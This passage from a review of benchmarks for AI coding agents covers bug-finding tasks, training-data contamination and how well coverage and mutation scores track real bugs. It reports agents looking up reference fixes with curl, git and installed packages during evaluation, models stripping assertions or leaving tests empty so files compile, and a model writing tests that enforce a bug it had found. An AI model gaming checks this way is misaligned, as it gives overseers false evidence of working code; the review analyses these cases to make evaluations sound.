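Other benchmarks require the agent to repair the bugs it finds, so the grader can use the developers' tests instead of comparing descriptions. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents *Active-SWE*, which has 1,663 tasks in eight languages. The agent gets a project and the names of the files to review, but no description of the bug. The main experiments used 400 of the tasks, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 20.0% of them. On a smaller set, it resolved 26% without an issue report and 59% with one.

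Naming the files is a considerable hint, because the developers' fix changed exactly those files. In a small experiment, the model GLM-5.2 resolved 15% of tasks with the original files, 10% when the researchers added 20 others, and 2.5% when it had to review the whole project.

Li and colleagues also try to give credit for bugs that nobody recorded. After changing the code, the model writes a test for each supposed bug fix. All the tests must fail before its change and pass after it, and a second model judges whether they demonstrate real bugs. Opus 4.8 met this standard on 75.0% of the tasks.

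That figure calls for more caution than the 20.0%, because the same model supplies the fix and the test. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a 10 kg parcel should cost 8. It changes `<=` to `<` in the correct function and writes a test asserting that 10 kg costs 8. The test fails before the change and passes after it, as required, so only the judge can reject it. Human experts accepted 68% of cases and the judge accepted 69%, which is reassuring, though similar totals can hide disagreements about individual cases. Experts also compared the validated bugs with the records and found that developers had already recorded 48% of Opus 4.8's and 10% of GPT-5.5's.

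*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from November 2026, gives the agent no file names. It contains 4,068 bugs from 100 projects in 22 languages, and for each project it uses a past version in which many bugs existed at once. It includes only "discoverable" bugs, where the project's own documentation, tests or code show what should happen. Three language models all had to agree that a bug was discoverable, which removed 40% of the candidates at that stage. In a sample of 50 bugs that passed, 49 were accepted as discoverable on first reading by at least three of four human reviewers.

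GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the most bugs, at 4.7%. On 20 of the projects, Lieret and colleagues measured how much different hints helped it:

| What Sol was told | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Which files the fixes change | 11.0% |
| Which lines the fixes change | 19.2% |
| Which lines, with a separate session for each bug | 39.2% |
| The text of the issues | 75.3% |

Lieret and colleagues conclude that the hard part is identifying and locating the bugs. The table suggests that recognising a bug is harder than locating it, because Sol fixed far more bugs when given an issue, which supplies the oracle by describing what is wrong, than when given the exact line number.

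SWE-sweep does not penalise changes that match no listed bug, as long as the existing tests still pass. Lieret and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that such a change may well fix a real bug that is not on the list. Unlisted bugs also lower measured precision in PROBE. But the rule favours agents that attempt many fixes. Language-model judges counted about 4,000 attempted fixes by Sol and 390 by Claude Opus 5, which scored 1.3%. Sol ranks above Opus 5, although it fixed a listed bug only about once in 20 attempts, compared with about once in seven for Opus 5.

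How an evaluator divides the work can matter more than the choice of model. Sol scored 4.7% on SWE-sweep, with one session per project, and up to 20.8% on PROBE, with hundreds of sessions and no requirement to fix anything. A figure for "bugs found" is hard to interpret without the number of sessions, the files each session covered and the total number of findings.

### Counting crashes

A crash can be recognized without a written oracle, so a benchmark that counts crashes doesn't need a list of bugs to check findings against. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) give a model the code of an open-source project and ask for inputs that make the project fail in as many distinct ways as possible. The 77 challenges come from 43 projects in C, C++ and Java. Each challenge contains at least one confirmed bug, but any other reproducible crash in the project also earns credit.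 Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the program in 60 challenges. In 13 others, none of the three models tested caused a crash.

The difficulty becomes counting the findings rather than confirming that they are real. The grader treats two crashes as different if the type of failure or the functions involved differ, so a single bug reached by several routes can count more than once. Sheng and colleagues limit this overcounting by crediting at most three crashes per challenge. Without the cap, Opus 4.8's total would have been a third higher.

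The total of 196 points out of 579 means little on its own because harder challenges earn more points, and the researchers acknowledge that they set the difficulty levels from the same three models' results. The number of challenges with at least one crash is easier to interpret.

Counting crashes also leaves out most of what testers look for. Lieret and colleagues had an agent classify the bugs in SWE-sweep, and only 22% were runtime or resource failures, while 41% produced incorrect output. A model could be very good at causing crashes without being able to work out what a program is supposed to do.

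### The designs side by side

| Ground truth | Benchmark | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants of a reference program | TestSuiteBench | Covering every requirement in a detailed specification | Bugs already in the reference program, and vague or missing requirements |
| Bugs that developers fixed later | PROBE, SWE-sweep, TestExplora, Active-SWE (recorded bugs) | Finding what maintainers notice and repair | Real bugs that nobody has fixed |
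| The model's own tests and a judge | Active-SWE (unrecorded bugs) | Backing up each claimed bug with a test | Errors that the model and the judge share |
| Distinct crashes | FuzzingBrain-Bench | Reaching inputs that make a program fail outright | Wrong results without a crash |

TestSuiteBench is the obvious choice for testing against a specification, as long as its score isn't read as a rate of finding real bugs. For unreported bugs, no single figure is enough. The best approach to copy is PROBE's, which is to publish recall, precision and the number of findings, and then check a sample of the unlisted ones. PROBE's panel cost $0.86 per finding, so an evaluator could have 100 findings judged for under $100 and grade a few dozen by hand to see whether the panel is reliable.

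## Checking whether the model has seen the answers

The scores in the preceding sections are valid only if the model worked out its own tests. Public projects keep the code, the developers' tests and the fixes in one place, so a model that trained on such a project, or an agent that can reach it during the evaluation, may be able to copy a test instead. The few public benchmarks built from such projects may therefore not all give valid scores.

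What counts as a leaked answer depends on the task. Suppose the parcel function is on GitHub. A model that has seen only the function still has to come up with 10 kg as a test input, but a model that has also seen `assert price(10) == 5` can reuse it. The main concern for test-writing tasks is therefore whether the tests were public. For tasks that involve reproducing a reported bug, a public fix is also a concern, because it shows which line was wrong and how the code should behave.

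### In training or during the evaluation

Contamination happens in training, often through copies of a benchmark. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for HumanEval's problems and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions as sources of contamination. These can preserve a problem without repeating its exact words.

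Synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model wrote, is a less obvious way for a model to see the answers. Matton and colleagues found that many problems in one popular synthetic collection closely resembled HumanEval problems. Adding this collection to a model's training raised its HumanEval score by 9% but didn't change its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems they had commissioned. LBPP is harder, so the extra training may instead have helped only with easy problems. Either way, the higher HumanEval score was a poor guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar problems.

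Look-up happens during the evaluation, when a coding agent searches a project's history or downloads its latest version. The agent can do this without any memory of the project. A new task is safe from contamination in an older model, but an agent can still look up the answer if it is online. A model without tools can't look anything up, but it may still remember the answer.

### The SWE Atlas correction

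In its May 2026 paper on SWE Atlas Test Writing, Scale Labs compared agents' answers with the reference solutions and found no clear evidence of leakage. Less than three months later, on 28 July, it announced that frontier models such as Fable-5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up fixes in the original public projects. The agents used curl, which downloads web pages, and git, which records a project's history. When the local history didn't help, some read the source files of installed packages instead.

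Scale Labs changed the dataset to prevent this, but didn't explain in its notice how it did so, how many tasks had been affected, or whether it reran the models already on the leaderboard. It also announced that newer models using mini-SWE-agent would get 500 steps instead of 250. Comparing those models' scores with scores from before July 2026 therefore mixes the effects of the correction and the higher step limit.

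The May and July findings could both be correct. The May paper covered older models, such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, which may not have looked anything up. Comparing finished answers can also miss an agent that reads a solution and then writes its own version.

Scale Labs calls the projects "contamination-resistant" because they use strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Such a licence may discourage companies from training on the code, but it can't prevent them from doing so or stop an agent from downloading the project.

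### ULT and PLT: clean and leaked functions

The largest attempt to measure contamination in test writing is ULT, short for UnLeakedTestbench. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, took real Python functions from The Stack v2, a huge public collection of source code, and filtered them in four steps:

1. Keep functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10, so that each has many branches to test.
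2. Drop functions that depend on other custom code in their project.
3. Check that each function runs on at least three different inputs. If it doesn't, let GPT-4o try to repair it up to three times, then discard it if it still fails.
4. Search The Stack v2 for tests of each function, and keep the function only if none turn up.

This left 3,909 functions. The last step searches for a test named after the function, such as `test_price`, or a line beginning `assert price`. It would miss a test called `test_light_parcel` that checks the result with `self.assertEqual(price(3), 5)`, a common style in Python. It would also reject a function if somebody had tested an unrelated function with the same name. ULT screens only for leaked tests. Its functions come from a collection that many developers use for training, so models have probably seen them.

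The comparison set, PLT (PreLeakedTestbench), has 18,169 functions. Huang and colleagues describe it in one place as the functions that failed the last step and in another as those functions plus all of ULT. The sizes they give fit the second description.

They asked 12 models for five tests per function, one at a time, and told the models to make each test different from the earlier ones. The average scores were:

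| Score over five tests | ULT | PLT | TestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 12.6% | 44.5% | 51.9% |
| Line coverage | 45.1% | 55.1% | 92.2% |
| Branch coverage | 30.2% | 40.1% | 82.0% |
| Mutation score | 40.2% | 50.8% | 49.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives much higher figures for correct tests, including 41.3% on ULT, but these contradict its own results table.)

If PLT includes ULT, the gap is larger than the table shows. The 14,260 leaked functions alone would average about 53% correct tests, compared with 12.6% for the clean ones.

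The mutation scores are best ignored. To save time, Huang and colleagues computed the PLT score on the 3,909 ULT functions plus 1,000 others. With one test per function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 16.6% on ULT and 46.1% on PLT. Both figures can be right only if the model killed about 161% of the mutants in the other 1,000 functions. Three models also have identical mutation scores on TestEval at every stage.

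### How much of the gap is memory

Leaked functions might be simpler, so Huang and colleagues compared functions of similar complexity. On functions with a complexity between 10 and 20, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached over 55% branch coverage on PLT and around 40% on ULT. That gap of roughly 15 percentage points is larger than the model's 11-point gap over all functions, so complexity doesn't explain the overall gap.

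Huang and colleagues collected both sets in the same way, so they conclude that the most likely explanation is "undoubtedly" that the models had trained on the leaked tests. This is too confident, because developers choose which functions to test and probably favour easy ones, such as a function that takes a weight and returns a price. A function that rewrites a folder of files can have just as many branches but be much harder to write an assertion for. Popular, well-written functions are also more likely to have public tests.

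Models' first tests covered nearly as many lines on ULT as on PLT (36.2% and 39.6%), but were correct far less often (12.7% and 48.4%). This gap could arise because the models had memorized the expected results from the developers' tests, or because the results of PLT's functions are easier to predict.

Huang and colleagues also interpret a decline in accuracy on TestEval as a sign of contamination. For one DeepSeek model, 72.9% of first tests were correct, but after twenty tests, only 42.6% of all tests were correct. They suggest that the model recalled its first answer and then had to start reasoning. But a tester who has used the obvious inputs has to move on to harder ones, which would lower accuracy even without contamination. Some models also showed no decline over the first five tests.

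The last piece of evidence is a set of correlations with BigCodeBench, a benchmark for writing code. Huang and colleagues argue that if a test-writing benchmark measures real skill, models that write better code should do better on it. These are the correlations for a model's first test, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship:

| Test-writing score | ULT | PLT | TestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
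| Correct tests | 0.79 (p = 0.002) | 0.52 (p = 0.080) | 0.56 (p = 0.059) |
| Line coverage | 0.66 (p = 0.019) | 0.26 (p = 0.409) | – |
| Branch coverage | 0.77 (p = 0.004) | 0.22 (p = 0.492) | – |

Each correlation is based on only 12 models. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.40 to 0.94 for the 0.79 correlation and about −0.08 to 0.84 for the 0.52 correlation. These intervals overlap so much that the data don't establish a real difference between ULT and PLT on correct tests. The models also come from just six families, so they aren't 12 independent cases. TestSuiteBench showed that a model's ability to write code and its ability to test it can differ, so scores on a good testing benchmark needn't track coding scores closely.

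ULT is still a useful set of hard Python functions with few known public tests. The 12 models tested had at most 33 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so their published scores aren't a baseline for a frontier model. An evaluator can run a new model on both sets and compare the gap between its scores with other models' gaps. The leaked functions may be easier, but every model gets the same ones, so an unusually large gap is stronger evidence that a model has seen the answers than the existence of a gap.

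### Code outside the public training data

Testing a model on private code avoids the need to guess what it has seen. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, Bekmyradov (2026) used SAP HANA, a commercial database system with about 40 million lines of source code that have never been public. He compared one of its components with LevelDB, a small open-source storage library from Google. Both use C++ and the same testing framework.

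In the main comparison, four models wrote complete test suites from the source code. Each prompt also included the first 50 lines of one of the project's test files, to show its conventions. If a test file didn't compile, the model saw the error and could try again, up to ten times. On SAP HANA, Bekmyradov also tried adding the header files, which declare the functions and classes that the code uses. The mutation scores were:

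| Model | SAP HANA, source only | SAP HANA, with headers | LevelDB, source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 25.1% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.4% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.2% | 9.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4% | 10.6% | 100% |

For comparison, 253 of the developers' 2,323 tests for the SAP HANA component killed 30.4% of its mutants. A second run gave broadly similar results.

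Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026), in *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, take the contrast as strong evidence that the models had memorised LevelDB. They note that header files helped on SAP HANA but made little difference on LevelDB, as if the models had already memorised them. They also show a generated LevelDB test nearly identical to the developers' own.

That generated test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have copied from its prompt rather than from memory. Bekmyradov's longer report uses the same pair to show how a model rewrote existing tests in a different experiment, where it had to extend a partial test suite and the prompt contained some of the developers' tests.

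The perfect scores on LevelDB are also less impressive than they seem. One of LevelDB's own test suites alone kills nearly 99% of the mutants, but Bekmyradov left it out of the human baseline, which lowered the baseline to 52.8%. If one broad suite can kill almost every mutant, a model could do the same without remembering any particular test. Qwen3-Coder killed every mutant while covering only 63% of the lines, so the other 37% contained no mutants.

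The two systems differ in size and complexity as well as exposure. The SAP HANA component has 70,678 lines of code to LevelDB's 21,207, and its dependencies are far more complicated. Many of the tests for the SAP HANA component never ran. Even after ten rounds of repair, only about 29% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's test files compiled. In later rounds, models sometimes got a file to compile by removing its assertions or leaving its tests empty.

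The study gives good evidence that scores on a small public project don't predict scores on a large private one, but it can't separate the effect of memorization from the effects of size and complexity. A large open-source database would be a closer match for the private project. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between SAP HANA and MySQL, but it studies unreliable tests rather than bug detection.

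### Checks for memorised answers

The easiest check is to compare the date each answer became public with the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data end. An answer becomes public when the developers publish the test or fix, which may be years before it is added to a benchmark. Kang and colleagues used this check when they tried LIBRO on bug reports from after the cut-off.

A lower score on newer tasks suggests that the model remembered the older ones, but the newer tasks may also be harder. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a steep drop in GPT-4's performance on medium and hard contest problems published after its training cut-off. An evaluator can help separate the two explanations by also running a model whose training ended before any of the tasks appeared. If that model does worse on the newer tasks too, they are probably harder. Comparing tasks by date does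 not reveal whether older tests resemble the answer to a new task, and it does not prevent a model from looking the answer up. Each new model also has a later cut-off, so fresh tasks keep running out.

The sets of clean and leaked tasks should differ only in whether the model could have seen them in training. Matching them on complexity alone isn't enough, as ULT and PLT show. A new pair of sets should also match in what the functions return, what they depend on, and how old and popular their projects are. This check still depends on knowing which tasks leaked, and searching one public collection can't show what a company trained on.

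**Renaming or rewriting the code** makes it harder for a model to recall an exact test. New names should still be meaningful, because replacing `price` with `f1` removes a clue about what the function should do, which alone could lower the score. A model that scores just as well after renaming may still have seen the answers. *Beyond the Black Box* cites experiments in which training on altered copies of test questions helped almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

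Changing what the code does is a more precise way to check for recall. If the evaluator lowers the parcel limit from 10 kg to 9 kg, a remembered test that checks that a 10 kg parcel costs 5 will fail, while a model that reads the code should try 9 kg. Counting the tests that fit only the old behaviour gives direct evidence of recall. Changing the behaviour takes more work in a large project, where other code may rely on it. The method also misses a model that remembers which kinds of input to try but works out the expected results from the changed code.

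**A model's output can show signs that it has seen the answers.** Some methods measure how well a model predicts a text, on the theory that it will better predict text it was trained on. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that these signals can be weak in modern models and that detection is hardest for closed models, whose training data are secret. Comparing generated tests with the developers' tests is simpler, but two people testing the parcel function at 3 kg would write nearly the same line without copying. Shared long passages, odd input values and mistakes are better evidence of copying than short matching tests.

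### Preventing look-up

An evaluator can do more about look-up than about contamination, because the evaluator controls the machine. The evaluator should first delete the project's later history, as PROBE did before its audits. SWE Atlas agents found source files in installed packages, so the evaluator should also search the machine for other copies of the answer, including newer versions of the project and the text of the reference tests.

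Next, the evaluator should install everything the project needs and then cut off internet access. If a task needs the network, the evaluator can allow a short list of sites that don't host the project. Blocking the network doesn't remove files already on the machine or answers the model has memorized. It may also fail to block web searches that the model's provider runs on its own servers, so the evaluator should turn those off separately.

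Reading the agent's commands is still worthwhile after these steps, because agents may find routes to the answers that nobody thought to block. A program can flag downloads, searches of the project's history and visits to package folders. A person should then judge the flagged cases, because reading a package to learn how to call it is ordinary work. If an evaluation has already finished and the logs show that an agent looked up answers, the affected tasks need to be rerun for every model in the comparison.

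Keeping tasks private helps against both problems, because an answer that was never public can't be in a public training set or on a website. But running a private task on a commercial model sends it to the model's provider, and Matton and colleagues warn that providers may later train on a sample of what users send them. Evaluators should check the provider's terms on data use before the first run, because a leak can't be undone.

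### Openness against freshness

Publishing a dataset lets other people use it, find its mistakes and compare their results, but it also makes the dataset a less reliable test over time, because copies can get into models' training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) observes that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and datasets, and that even restricted ones can reach training data indirectly. Widely used benchmarks are likely to have more copies.

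Matton and colleagues faced this choice with LBPP and published it anyway, acknowledging that future leakage would be "impossible to control". They thought an open dataset was more valuable than one kept private or offered only through a controlled service. With a hidden dataset, outsiders can't examine a model's failures and have to trust that the tasks are sound.

SAP HANA's code is private, so models are very unlikely to have seen it in training. But the privacy also means that outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and Bekmyradov couldn't publish even the score of the developers' full test suite.

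Huang and colleagues published ULT's functions and a scoring program but withheld their reference tests. This compromise suits test writing particularly well, because the program can run a model's tests and measure their coverage without the reference tests. The licence discourages users from posting good generated tests online but can't prevent it. Benchmarks like SWT-Bench can't withhold their answers, since the fixes and developers' tests were public before the benchmark existed. Their builders can only add newer bugs or release part of the data, and neither undoes the exposure of tasks already published.

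## Choosing a score that tracks bug detection

A model's score can mislead even if the model has never seen the answers, because most of the usual scores don't count the bugs that tests find. Tests can compile, pass and run every line of a program without exposing any of its bugs. Evaluators have many scores to choose from, but little evidence about which ones go up when tests catch more real bugs.

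Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on tests written by language models. In their data, coverage and mutation scores ranked models well when the code under test was correct, but coverage was almost useless when the code was buggy.

### Compiling and passing

The share of tests that compile and the share that pass mostly measure waste. If a team asks for 100 tests and can use 72, it must repair or discard the other 28. Zhao and colleagues recommend treating both figures as measures of cost-effectiveness and keeping them separate from bug detection.

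A test can pass without checking anything. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write 14,320 test files for Java functions, using four generation methods. Of these files, 72.1% were usable. One method, a tool called Panta, returned a placeholder for 1,073 of its 3,580 tasks. The placeholder's only assertion is that true is true, so it can compile and pass, and a simple pass rate would count it as a success.

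A failing test is just as hard to interpret. Another 623 files failed because an assertion did not match the function's behavior. Shi and colleagues assume that the function is correct, so these assertions are wrong by definition. If a function had a bug, a test that exposed it would be counted in the same category. A pass rate can therefore show how many tests are usable for regression testing, but not how many bugs they find.

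### How well coverage and mutation scores track real bugs

Zhao and colleagues chose 318 Java methods from Defects4J that developers had changed to fix a bug. Each method exists in both the buggy and the fixed version, and its bug makes at least one of the developers' tests fail. They ran 11 models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite from the fixed version of every method and another from the buggy version. This produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests.

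A suite detects a bug if it contains at least one fail-to-pass test. The suites that models wrote from the fixed versions represent regression testing.

For these suites, the researchers compared each setting's coverage and mutation score with the share of bugs its tests detected. The table gives the correlations across the 13 settings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none at all:

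| Score | Averaged over methods | All methods pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Mutation score, all mutants | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Mutation score, only mutants the tests reach | 0.49 | −0.08 |

(Modified condition coverage counts combinations of conditions. A decision such as "heavier than 10 kg and going abroad" has two conditions and so four combinations.)

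Every method counts equally in the first column. A few long methods with many branches or mutants can dominate the result in the second column, which may be why most of its correlations are weaker.

The last two rows show that "mutation score" is ambiguous. Suppose a method has 20 mutants, and a suite reaches 10 of them and kills 9. Its score is 45% if all mutants count, or 90% if only those it reached count. The 90% score leaves out mutants in code the suite never ran, where a bug could just as easily be. Only the score based on all mutants was a good indicator of how well a suite detects real bugs.

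Longer test suites don't explain these results. When the researchers kept exactly 3, 5 or 10 tests from each suite, the correlations were 0.68, 0.86 and 0.86 for average branch coverage, and 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83 for the full mutation score.

However, thirteen data points is a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. For statement coverage it runs from about 0.10 to 0.87, so it would be rash to conclude that branch coverage is the better guide. The settings also aren't fully independent, because two models appear twice. All the code is Java, every model got the same kind of prompt, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

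The link between these scores and bug detection may also hold only when nobody is trying to raise the score. General ability probably explains the link, because a model that understands a method better will reach more of its code and predict more of its results. Giving a model a list of missed lines would raise its coverage without improving that understanding. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether techniques that raise coverage or mutation scores also help tests detect more bugs. Testuary's mutation score relied on this kind of feedback, so it warrants the same caution as a measure of bug detection.

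Within a single model, the link between these scores and bug detection nearly disappeared. Correlations were typically below 0.2 for coverage and also weak for mutation scores. The researchers calculated these correlations by drawing 1,000 random batches of 100 methods and checking whether batches with higher scores also had more detected bugs.

Each model wrote only one suite per version of a method, so the batches differed mainly in which methods they contained. If a model covers 95% of one method and 70% of another, those figures are little help in predicting which of the two bugs its tests would catch. But a team trying out a new prompt wants to know whether a second, more thorough suite for the same method would catch more bugs, and the experiment doesn't show this.

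### When the code is already wrong

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the suites that models had written from buggy code. Coverage of the buggy version correlated only weakly with bug detection, both across models and within them. Mutation scores don't apply to buggy code.

The Java function mentioned earlier, which compares two pieces of text, shows why coverage fails. Its bug appears only when the same text, such as "abc", is stored in two different types of object.

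The model tested this case whether it saw the fixed or the buggy version. It asserted that the result is true after seeing the fixed version and false after seeing the buggy one. On the buggy code, both tests follow the same path and get the same coverage, but only the first exposes the bug. The second test has the right input but the wrong oracle, which coverage doesn't detect because it measures only what the inputs reach.

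Coverage on code of unknown quality measures what share of the code the tests ran. To show that the tests find bugs, an evaluator has to give the model buggy code and count the bugs the tests catch.

### Where the habits come from

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier evaluations of language models that write unit tests, excluding papers that proposed a new tool. Fifteen measured coverage, five reported mutation results, and four measured whether the tests detected real bugs. Only one, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2025), gave the models buggy code.

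The review traces these choices to test generators that predate language models, such as EvoSuite, a tool for Java. These tools are used for regression testing, which assumes that the program has no bugs. Under that assumption, it makes sense to score tests by how much of the program they run and how many artificial faults they would detect. *Unit Test Case Generation with Transformers and Focal Context*, the earliest evaluation in the review, used similar scores in 2020, and later evaluators mostly did the same.

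Language models don't need the old assumption, because they can read documentation and sometimes write a test that exposes a bug in the code they were given. The old scores survive partly out of habit, but probably also because they don't require a collection of real bugs.

### Why older studies were more sceptical

Testing researchers had doubts about these scores long before language models wrote tests. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests.

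Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness fell to low or moderate. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target, since high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

Measuring a test suite's effectiveness with mutants raises the question of whether mutants are a fair substitute for real bugs. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (2014) used 357 real faults and found a strong correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that the earlier analysis had ignored the size of the test suites.

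Papadakis and colleagues used 231 faults from Defects4J and 68 from C programs, and drew test suites from a mix of developer-written and automatically generated tests. Across suites of all sizes, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they were only about 0.05 to 0.20. One reason is that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault, so most of the score was noise. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) later proposed a way to estimate how well a set of test goals, such as mutants, represents a given fault.

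Mutation scores could still be useful despite the weak correlation. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the top-scoring 10% of suites with random suites of the same size. The top suites were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. These averages cover only the faults with a statistically significant improvement, which were 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. Choosing the suite with the highest mutation score can therefore improve fault detection even when small differences in the score mean little.

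Zhao and colleagues describe their results as substantially different from those of 2014 and 2018, but the results conflict less than this suggests. The older studies compared random selections from one pool of tests. Zhao and colleagues also found weak correlations when they did something similar, pooling all the models' suites and holding the number of tests equal. Their strong correlations come from comparing one model with another, which neither older study did.

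The older studies and the 2026 data differ on how suite size relates to score. In the older studies, each extra test usually exercised another part of a large program, so bigger suites scored higher almost automatically. In the 2026 data, each suite tests a single method, and the number of tests had almost no correlation with the mutation score (0.03).

The studies also disagree about whether the type of coverage matters. Inozemtseva and Holmes found the types almost interchangeable and suggested using the simplest. In the newer data, the correlation between statement and branch coverage was only 0.75, so evaluators should say which type they measured and preferably report both.

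### What an average leaves out

A test suite with high coverage may still repeatedly omit the same kinds of cases. Shi and colleagues looked for such gaps in tests for 895 complex Java functions, with 700 simpler functions for comparison.

For each function, a program listed inputs to test based on the function's parameters. It listed zero and a negative value for a number, and an empty text and "null", Java's marker for a missing object, for a piece of text. If the function compared a number with a fixed limit, the program also listed values below, at and above the limit, which could be 3, 10 and 20 kg for the parcel function. It then checked which of these inputs the tests supplied.

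Tests supplied the values "true" and "false" about 93% of the time, but empty values only 38.8% of the time, null 34.8% and negative numbers 23.8%. Tests can reach full branch coverage despite these gaps. For example, if a function rejects text that is null or empty, one test with empty text and one with ordinary text cover both branches, but neither tries null.

Much of the gap depends on the prompt. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 tried a value exactly at the limit in 50% of the cases that called for one. When the prompt told it to plan its tests before writing them, this rose to 95%, and its use of null rose from 33% to 66%. If a model scores low on one kind of input, it therefore makes sense to try a better prompt before rejecting the model.

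The tests were weaker still on error handling. When the researchers removed the body of a "catch" block, the code that deals with an error, the tests detected the change only 10% of the time. To detect it, a test has to trigger the error, which can mean simulating a broken file or a failed connection. The tests' checks on results were better than their choice of inputs. In the cases they reached, the tests detected 84% of changes to a returned value, but only 33% of changes to the contents of certain complex objects.

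Shi and colleagues also argue that PIT, a standard mutation tool, exaggerates how thorough the tests are. They report that the tests killed PIT's mutants for 44.5% of catch blocks and 92.7% of "if" conditions. But PIT could create mutants for only 45.3% of the catch blocks and 93.0% of the conditions. The two figures are within one percentage point of each other for all six constructs that have both. The kill rates may therefore mostly reflect what PIT can mutate, so they are poor evidence of how much it exaggerates.

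The gaps in the inputs may also be smaller than they look. Every object counts as needing a null test, even if the surrounding project would never pass a null value. The program couldn't work out the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests, so it may have overlooked some inputs that the tests already cover. The experiment also contains no real bugs, so it can't show how many the missing tests would have caught. Such bugs do exist, since some of the maintainers' fixes in PROBE are for unusual values that the code didn't handle. The breakdown shows what a suite may leave untested and gives the tester a list of cases to add.

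### Coding agents against human testers

Coding agents' tests now score higher than people's on the usual measures. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the developers' tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three agents to write new ones. The agents could run their tests but had no internet access. The researchers also renamed parts of the code to make memorised tests less useful.

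| | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Cursor (Grok 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Mutation score, all projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Mutation score, up to 1,000 lines | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| Mutation score, 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Tests that still pass on stubs | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

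The agents' lead shrinks as projects grow, and on the largest projects Codex falls slightly behind the developers. The last row uses stubs like those in SWE Atlas, but for every function. By that measure, Claude Code and Cursor wrote more empty tests than the developers did.

Pasternak and colleagues attribute much of the agents' advantage to the number of tests they write. Claude Code wrote an average of 219 tests per C++ project, compared with the developers' 49. But this explanation doesn't fit Codex, which wrote fewer tests than the developers in all three languages and still had a higher mutation score in each. Claude Code also used 7.3 times as many input tokens (chunks of text that a model reads) as Codex for each mutant killed.

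None of this establishes that agents are better than people at finding bugs. Pasternak and colleagues made their mutants from the projects' existing code and didn't measure the detection of real bugs. The strong correlations that Zhao and colleagues found don't establish it either, because their study compared models only with one another. Developers also write many tests in response to reported bugs, as Kang and colleagues found, but a test doesn't get a higher mutation score for guarding against a mistake that people have really made.

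The agents' working notes show how a test suite can score highly while enforcing a bug. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol found that a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2π*r*² instead of π*r*². It then wrote a test requiring an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, which is twice the true value. The test increases coverage and kills any mutant that changes the faulty formula's result, but it will also fail once somebody corrects the formula.

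The instructions are partly to blame, since they required a passing suite and forbade changes to the code. But the problem also occurred in other runs. The researchers examined 675 runs by the same model, and in 11.1% of them the final tests enforced an error, accepted accidental output or checked too little. Evaluations should therefore give agents a separate way to report suspected bugs, so that they don't have to choose between a correct test and a passing one.

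### Counting bugs and grading by rubric

Counting the real bugs that tests detect is the most direct score, but the result applies only to bugs like those in the collection. The score also needs a penalty, like SWT-Bench's, for tests that fail on correct code. Zhao and colleagues don't apply one, which is reasonable for studying correlations but not for a benchmark.

In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of the field, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting two rates for each test suite:

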